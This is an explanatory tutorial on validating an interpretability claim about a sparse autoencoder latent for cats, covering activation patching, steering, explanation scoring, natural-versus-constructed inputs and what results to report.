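Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, and disabling it tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two heads can carry the animal from "feline" to "entity", restoring one may be enough to activate the latent, but disabling one changes little because the other still works. If the latent needs both heads, disabling one stops it, but restoring only one has no effect.

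The researcher should therefore fix the list of components using natural text alone, then disable all of them together on the constructed prompt. The best way is to patch in the opposite direction, giving each component the output it had on "canine entity". Setting the outputs to zero is simpler, but a component may never output zero.

Suppose that disabling the components lowers the latent's activation from 38 to 10 on natural text, a loss of 74%, and from 35 to 11 on "feline entity", a similar loss of 69% (invented numbers again). If the activation on the gradient-built prompt falls only from 37 to 33, a loss of 11%, most of it must come from elsewhere. As a control, the researcher can disable equally many other components from the same layers. If this lowers the activation almost as much, the drop may come from general damage to the model.

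A small loss can be misleading, because components that are normally inactive sometimes take over when others fail. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work that found this backup behaviour in language models. If the loss on "feline entity" is unexpectedly small, the researcher should check whether any component became more active after the others were turned off.

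### What the latent does once it is active

Even if the usual components activate the latent on "feline entity", the rest of the model might not use it as it normally does. One can test this by subtracting the latent's activation times its direction from the model's running total and measuring how the next-token scores change. In an example with invented scores, removing the latent lowers the score of " cat" relative to " dog" by 2.4 in natural text, where its activation was 40, and by 2.1 on "feline entity", where its activation was 35. The effect per unit of activation is 0.06 in both cases.

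We can't answer this question from the activation alone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) highlights a footnote by Templeton and colleagues on how switching off a latent changes Claude 3 Sonnet's output. A gradient-based estimate predicted the effect far better than the latent's activation did.

For latent 4414, though, this is the least informative of the three tests. The latent is so close to the end of the model that much of its effect goes straight to the output scores. Adding its direction therefore raises the score of " cat" by about the same amount in any context. The test is more useful for a latent in the middle of the model, where many later components could respond to it differently.

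### Noise and token replacement

These interventions put the model in states that no text produced, so they can create artefacts. Corrupting the prompt can also create them. Some researchers add random noise to the key token's embedding instead of replacing the token with another word. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. This removes the token's information without requiring a suitable substitute, but such embeddings did not occur in training.

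Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the results with noise peaked in the MLP layers around layer 16, which suggested that the processing was concentrated there. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with token replacement, which was barely visible. On the sentences about John and Mary, the two methods detected different sets of heads. With noise, a first-layer head that earlier work had found helpful received a negative score.

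They then looked at the three heads that copy the right name. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads, which determine where these three attend, gave a restoration score of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. The noise evidently disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove.

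Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks. They still recommend replacing tokens whenever possible. Replacing "feline entity" with "canine entity" adds no new oddness, but both phrases are equally odd, so only the natural pair can show whether that oddness matters.

### Patching a single direction

Instead of a whole component, a researcher may want to patch one direction within it, such as a direction for cats. This leaves everything else alone, but it can produce the right result by the wrong route. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, one computes

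$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the signal.

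Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the signal, but $h_3$ hasn't changed. The variation in $h_1$ has switched on $h_2$, which stays off for every input.

Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for directions that encode which name comes first in the sentences about John and Mary. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

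| What they patched | Layer 8's neurons (%) | Running total after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole set of activations | −8 | 123.6 |

The direction in layer 8's neurons stops seeming important when one removes the part that can't reach the output or patches the whole layer. The direction in the running total passes both checks. For the running total, calling a part "disconnected" means only that the three name-copying heads don't use it.

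Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and argue that the check can reject a good explanation. In the small network, they split $h_3$ itself into connected and disconnected parts. Patching along the connected part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

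That figure depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to patch along the connected part without rescaling it. The formula assumes a length of 1, and the connected part is shorter. After rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its connected part points the same way. The small network therefore can't show that the check works, so the argument depends on the evidence from GPT-2.

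Wu and colleagues object to that evidence too. The patch along the direction in layer 8's neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the scores by nearly half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. That seems reasonable for a single component. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, because such a direction may work only for those two facts.

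A researcher who looks for a cat direction in a layer's neurons should take both sides' precautions by finding it with many sentences, testing it on others, and checking whether patching the whole layer has a similar effect. Latent 4414's direction is less prone to the problem because its SAE learned to reconstruct activations, and nobody chose the direction for its effect when patched.

### Pathways that only an intervention opens

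Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching part of an activation carries a general risk of producing unnatural states. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but a patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including SAE reconstruction.

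If a changed activation departs from those that natural inputs produce, this does no harm to a claim about the model's behaviour as long as the departure has no effect on later layers. It can be serious if it activates something that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of their examples, a small network gives inputs of class A a positive score and inputs of class B a score of 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations of the two B inputs gives both a positive score, as if they were As. But for one of them, the whole score of 0.5 comes from a hidden unit that stays at zero on every natural input. A natural A input also scores 0.5, so the problem can't be detected from the output.

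The same patch can also work in one context and fail in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched input keeps its label A while a value supplied by the context is below 0.75, and becomes class C above that. Without the patch, the input becomes class C only when the value exceeds 1.

Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far a patch moves activations from natural ones and repeating it in different contexts, and they suggest checking for units that become active only after the patch. Another option is to move the patched activations back to the nearest blend of natural ones. This removes the false A in the small network, but it is only a partial safeguard because a blend of two natural activations may itself never occur. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that kept patched activations closer to natural averages, and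 the patches worked as well as before.

When a patch restores latent 4414, the researcher should also check the other latents in layer 24. If the patch activates dozens that were inactive on both original prompts, the restoration score may reflect a state the model never enters without patching.

### Steering at different strengths

Steering means raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model writes, to see how the text changes. Unlike removing a latent from one prompt, it can push the activation well beyond its natural range. Ronge and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with published SAEs, and many of the results fit the latents' labels. For example, when they steered with a coffee latent from layer 18 at a strength of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

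Other latents were less predictable. A layer 15 latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a strength of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A layer 16 tennis latent changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis only at 2. Steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

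These are selected examples, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't show how common such failures are. They also used only one random seed at each strength, so the appearance of "tea" at strength 6 may partly be luck. Comparing the scores of "coffee" and "tea" at each strength would have been more reliable than comparing one sampled sentence. Still, the examples show that an effect at one strength, in one layer or in one sentence may not carry over to another. If removing latent 4414 has the expected effect after "feline entity", the researcher should repeat the test in several natural contexts and at activations that the latent reaches in ordinary text.

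The contexts should include some where a word shares only its spelling with the labelled concept. Ronge and colleagues found a latent in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" that also activates on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Testing only sentences about coffee would have made the label look right. The equivalent test for latent 4414 uses a sentence about cataracts or catheters. If the latent represents the animal, suppressing it there should make little difference.

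## Testing the finding on natural text and reading the results together

If "feline entity" activates latent 4414 through the same components as natural text about cats, that is a finding about one phrase. A description of the latent also covers a vast number of passages that nobody has run through the model. The decisive check is to use the finding to predict the latent's activations on some of those passages and count how often the predictions are right.

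### Turning the result into a prediction

A prediction about latent 4414 should concern passages on which the hypotheses disagree. Predicting only that it activates on text about cats is too weak, because most such text is about pets, and a latent for pet vocabulary would activate on it too. If the latent responds to the animal, it should activate on the word for the cat in veterinary notes and wildlife surveys, and stay at zero in affectionate posts about rabbits. If it responds to pet vocabulary, both predictions should fail. Before running the model, the researcher should write down these predictions and the activation that will count as a response. The test passages should have played no part in forming the hypothesis.

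Two samples are needed. The first consists of tokens on which the latent is active, drawn from its whole range. At the density that Neuronpedia lists, a million tokens contain about 1,710 of these. In an invented example, 400 of them have activations above 20 and the other 1,310 are weaker. The researcher reads 50 from each group and finds that 48 of the strong ones and 30 of the weak ones refer to cats. The estimate for all active tokens is then

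$$\frac{0.96 \times 400 + 0.60 \times 1310}{1710} \approx 0.68$$

so about a third of the latent's activations have nothing to do with cats, although its top 20 examples might be flawless.

The second sample is for finding misses, so it should come from searching a collection of text for words such as "cat", "kitten" and "feline", without looking at the latent. The next step is to check how many of these mentions activate the latent. A random sample of tokens where the latent is at zero would be almost useless, since hardly any of them mention a cat.

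### Scoring the prediction

Plain accuracy is a poor score for a latent that is so rarely active, because always predicting "inactive" would be right on 99.8% of tokens. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active tokens predicted correctly and the share of inactive tokens predicted correctly, so always predicting "inactive" scores 0.5.

The score also needs a baseline, because people can often guess the answer without any explanation of the latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

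$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

on examples that nobody used to write the explanation. If people are right 85% of the time with the explanation and 70% without it (invented figures), the explanation is worth 15 points.

A language model usually takes the place of the people. In one common test, it reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a serious flaw in how researchers prepare these passages. The test results that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small latents come from passages cut to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation. In a sample of 500 latents, the strongest token was the ninth in 91.3% of the activating passages. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token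 was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

The rule's score of 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from code. If the marks in the non-activating passages fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. The language models also rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so there is little sign that they used it. Their scores may be sound, but a score of 0.838 isn't evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

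Cutting the passages at random points removes this shortcut. On natural passages cut this way, a commercial model called Jev predicted the activations of 49 latents with an average correlation of 0.331. The correlation fell to 0.013 with shuffled explanations, and the best rule based only on a token's position scored 0.015. Jev's correlation is modest, but nearly all of it depends on having the right explanation. For latent 4414, the researcher should likewise vary where the cat appears and repeat the test with another latent's description, such as one for birds.

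### Whether synthetic images help people predict

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the responses of units in Inception-V1. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The images were either photographs or images made by gradient search, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. The participant then had to say which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit.

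In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images, and about half the time with no examples. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When these participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing units with especially clear synthetic images made no significant difference.

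One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage as examples because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should tell people how a unit behaves on natural inputs, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these show more precisely what a unit responds to. This reply is convincing if the question is how latent 4414 behaves on ordinary text. But the result doesn't mean that the synthetic images were artefacts. Participants scored 82% with them, which is far above chance, and some of the gap may have arisen because the images were hard to read, as a few participants called them exhausting.

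If gradient search separates causes from cues, it should help most when people have to say which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 people recruited online. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, one with a square placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with the square where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more strongly.

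People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as examples, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, including photographs, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the version in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63%. Synthetic images therefore gave people no measurable advantage over other examples in working out what caused the activation. The test was fairly crude, because a square of fixed size may miss part of the relevant area or cover other things, but this affected every kind of example.

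Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on nine image models, and people scored about 80% with natural examples. For two of the models, they then replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and came close to chance with synthetic ones. They tested photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles only with natural examples, and accuracy fell further.

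The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This suggests that the units did not respond to one thing at their peak and another below it, which would have made the harder test unfair. People had apparently learned to recognise the strongest cases without learning much about the rest. A description of latent 4414 based on its top 20 passages could have the same weakness, and only a sample from the whole range would reveal it.

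Results for image units may not carry over to language models. A comparable test for text would show people either gradient-built prompts for a latent or the passages that activate it most, then ask which of two new passages activates it. Cardoso and colleagues' raters judged prompts but didn't have to predict anything from them.

### When natural examples mislead

Natural examples have problems of their own. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons in BERT's last layer, and did so separately for four collections of text. The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of these three:

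- Among questions from the website Quora, they asked what songs mean.
- Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event.
- Among sentences from novels, somebody took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections, so a confident interpretation based on only one collection would probably have been wrong. They saw patterns in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent something.

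Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in a given direction often share a topic because they are neighbours. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see a pattern.

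Some patterns did hold across collections, though. In any one collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four. Those 1.9% are the relationships worth trusting, and a researcher could not have picked them out from one collection.

SAEs are meant to find directions with a single meaning, so latent 4414 may be less prone to this problem than a BERT neuron. In any case, researchers can address it with little effort by testing the prediction on several collections, such as pet forums, news reports, novels and veterinary notes, and giving the score for each. Chen cites work by van der Ben and colleagues (2026) in which the choice of text and examples affected explanation scores more than the type of SAE did.

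Top examples can also change while much of a unit's behaviour stays the same. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to give the same answers while changing which photographs activated its units most. In one version, they pushed goldfish photographs to the top for the units of a whole layer, and the classifier's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

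The synthetic images for these units hardly changed. One still suggested cats, although most of the unit's top photographs now showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that synthetic images are more reliable than photographs, because they didn't try to manipulate the synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues did manipulate synthetic images, using a fooling circuit. Agreement between the two kinds of example is informative because either kind can suggest a feature that the other doesn't.

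Images sampled from a unit's whole activation range would have been less misleading than the top few. The average rank correlation between a unit's activations before and after the goldfish manipulation was 0.65, so much of the original ordering remained below the top few images.

### How often a latent misses its concept

A latent whose activations all fit its description may still fail to activate on many other passages that fit equally well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests how reliably each latent activates on such text, using ten new passages per latent that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to resemble the latent's own examples.

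In an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The failures don't seem to be the writer's fault, because when human judges compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples, they called 79% indistinguishable, almost the same as the 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

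Only about 6% of the interpretable latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, so a typical latent is fairly dependable. The true share may be higher, because the study left out rare latents and those that stopped activating when their passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of latents from the SAEs with a million latents. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Latent 4414 comes from a smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is mildly encouraging, though the study tested a different layer.

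One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay off in a passage about algebra because a latent for algebra is already active. Similarly, a latent for veterinary medicine might fire on the word "feline" and leave latent 4414 at zero, even though the model represents the text as being about a cat.

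The type of SAE also affects how a latent responds to rewording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies SAEs that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each token. A latent near the cutoff can drop out when the text is reworded because other latents now score higher. The SAEs for Gemma use thresholds instead, but rewording can similarly turn off a latent near its threshold. If "feline entity" fails to activate latent 4414, the researcher should therefore check its value before the threshold and which other latents are active.

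### Separating the concept from the cues

A two-by-two design shows how much the concept and the cues each contribute to the activation. It needs four groups of passages, ideally natural ones:

- posts about beloved pet cats, with both the concept and the cues
- veterinary notes about cats, with the concept only
- posts about beloved pet rabbits, with the cues only
- veterinary notes about cattle, with neither

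The notes about cattle match the notes about cats in style, and the posts about rabbits match the posts about cats, so we can compare animals without also comparing two kinds of writing. The activations in this section's remaining examples are invented, and smaller than earlier ones to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the mean activations are as follows.

| | Pet cues present | Pet cues absent |
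|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 10 | 6 |
| Cat absent | 3 | 0 |

The effect of the concept is the difference a cat makes, averaged over the cases with and without the cues, and the effect of the cues is the difference they make, averaged over the cases with and without a cat.

$$\text{concept effect} = \frac{(10 - 3) + (6 - 0)}{2} = 6.5$$

$$\text{cue effect} = \frac{(10 - 6) + (3 - 0)}{2} = 3.5$$

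The latent responds mainly to cats, and pet cues raise its activation somewhat. If the researcher has no veterinary notes about cats and fills that cell with the bare phrase "feline entity", the activation is only 1.

$$\text{concept effect} = \frac{(10 - 3) + (1 - 0)}{2} = 4$$

$$\text{cue effect} = \frac{(10 - 1) + (3 - 0)}{2} = 6$$

The conclusion has reversed, and the latent now seems to respond mainly to the cues. But the latent is the same as before, and the researcher has only replaced natural passages with an odd phrase.

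The design is fragile because the difference between the two effects always equals the concept-only mean minus the cues-only mean, which is 6 − 3 = 3 in the first case and 1 − 3 = −2 in the second. The other two cells cancel out, and they are the easy ones to fill, since cats usually come with their cues and most text has neither. The comparison therefore depends only on the two combinations that natural text seldom contains and that researchers are most tempted to construct. Ma and colleagues had to construct both to test their reasoning latents.

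A large interaction is a warning sign. It means that the effect of adding a cat depends heavily on whether the cues are present. With natural passages, a cat adds 7 when the cues are present and 6 when they are absent, so the interaction is 1. With "feline entity", it adds 7 with the cues and 1 without them, so the interaction is 6. The latent might need the animal and the cues together, or one cell might contain a bad example. The researcher can't tell which from the averages, and so should report all four means and the spread within each cell.

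### A ladder of contexts

The researcher can test whether the bare phrase is a bad example by making it more like ordinary text in small steps, without bringing back the pet cues. The table shows how the two-by-two design would change if the activation from each step were used in the concept-only cell.

| Text | Activation | Concept effect | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feline entity" alone | 1 | 4 | 6 |
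| "The report mentioned a feline entity" | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A full veterinary report that calls the animal a "feline entity" | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| The same report with "feline patient" | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary prose about a cat, without pet cues | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The activation rises as the text becomes more natural and levels off at 6, so 6 is a much better value for the cell than 1. Most of the original shortfall came from missing context. In the third and fourth rows, surrounding the odd phrase with a full report raises the activation by 4, and replacing the phrase inside the report adds only 1 more.

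If the activation instead stayed near 1 on every row and jumped to 10 only when the lap and the purring returned, the latent would depend on the cues after all. With a gradient-built prompt, the risk is usually of overstating what the latent responds to. If a fragment of the prompt activates the latent strongly on its own but not in any sentence a person might write, the first result was probably an artefact.

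The context can also cause the increase by itself, since a veterinary report may contain its own cues, such as a mention of whiskers. The researcher should run the same ladder with "bovine" in place of "feline" and a cow in place of the cat. If the report about the cow also reaches 5, the latent is responding to something in the report other than a cat. The researcher should also decide in advance which row will fill the cell, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the expected answer. The best choice is the row with the most natural text that still lacks the cues.

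### Reading mixed results

By this stage the researcher has an activation, a measure of how natural the input is, a comparison of processing paths and a score for the prediction. These four results won't always support the same conclusion. The table covers the 16 combinations of results for a cue-stripped phrase about cats.

If the latent activates strongly on the phrase, the researcher predicts that it will also activate on natural text about cats without pet cues, and stay off when the cues appear without a cat. If the activation is low, the researcher predicts that it will stay low on natural text about cats unless the cues are present. The path is the "same" if the model processes the phrase much as it processes matched natural text about cats. When the activation is low, this can apply only to the layers before the latent, since the latent didn't respond.

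| Activation | Input | Path | Claim if the prediction holds | Claim if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Natural | Same | The latent responds to cats without the cues, by its usual mechanism. | The phrase is a real trigger, but "cats" is the wrong description or too broad. |
| High | Natural | Different | The latent responds to cats, and this phrase may reach it by a second route. | The phrase may belong to another genuine trigger, such as crossword clues. |
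| High | Unnatural | Same | The latent responds to cats, and the odd wording does no visible harm. | The response looks normal, but the researcher has misread what causes it. |
| High | Unnatural | Different | The latent responds to cats, on the evidence of the natural text alone. | The response is probably an artefact. |
| Low | Natural | Same | The latent depends on the cues. | The latent misses some mentions of cats, and this is one of them. |
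| Low | Natural | Different | The latent depends on the cues in the text tested, but this phrase may have failed for another reason. | The latent may not cover this kind of text. |
| Low | Unnatural | Same | The latent depends on the cues, and the phrase agrees with the natural text. | A threshold or a competing latent may have kept the latent off. |
| Low | Unnatural | Different | The latent depends on the cues, on the evidence of the natural text alone. | The phrase was too strange to test anything. |

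The last two columns matter most. If the prediction holds, the natural text is the main evidence for the claim, and the constructed phrase can only add support. No combination of the other results justifies the original description if the prediction fails, though they help identify what to investigate next.

Real results are usually less clear. If a prediction holds for 90% of veterinary notes but only 40% of novels, the claim should cover only veterinary notes. The researcher should treat a row with a path score of 0.5 as undecided, because the score falls between "same" and "different".

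### What a null result is worth

A phrase's failure to activate the latent is weaker evidence of cue dependence if similar phrases often fail to activate even a latent that represents the concept. Suppose a latent that represents cats stays off for 50% of phrases as odd as "feline entity" but for only 10% of natural veterinary sentences. A latent that depends entirely on pet cues stays off for all of them. Zero activation on "feline entity" is then 1 / 0.5 = 2 times as likely if the latent depends on cues, and zero activation on a veterinary sentence is 1 / 0.1 = 10 times as likely. If both hypotheses seemed equally probable beforehand, the first result alone raises the probability of cue dependence from 50% to 67%, and the second alone raises it to 91%.

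One can estimate these failure rates by testing similar phrases on latents whose meaning is better established. If those latents usually activate, for example a bird latent on "avian entity" and a cattle latent on "bovine entity", the construction works and a zero on "feline entity" is meaningful evidence. If they usually stay off, the zero is very weak evidence. Trying twenty more phrases of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they could all fail for the same reason.

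### What to report

A reader can't judge the result from the activation and a label. The report should include:

- every phrase that the researcher tried, including the ones that failed
- the token at which the researcher read the latent, and its value before and after the threshold
- the cross-entropy and path scores of the phrase, next to those of matched natural passages
- the prediction as it stood before the test, and its score in each collection of text and each part of the activation range
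- the score of a shuffled explanation and of the best rule that ignores the explanation
- all four means from the two-by-two design, with the number of passages in each cell and the texts that filled it

For latent 4414, an invented summary might read: "The latent activated on 88% of mentions of cats in veterinary notes and 61% in novels, and on 4% of posts about pet rabbits. The phrase 'feline entity' activated it weakly on its own but normally within a full report." This is longer than "references to cats and related contexts", but another researcher could use it to predict the latent's activation on a new passage.
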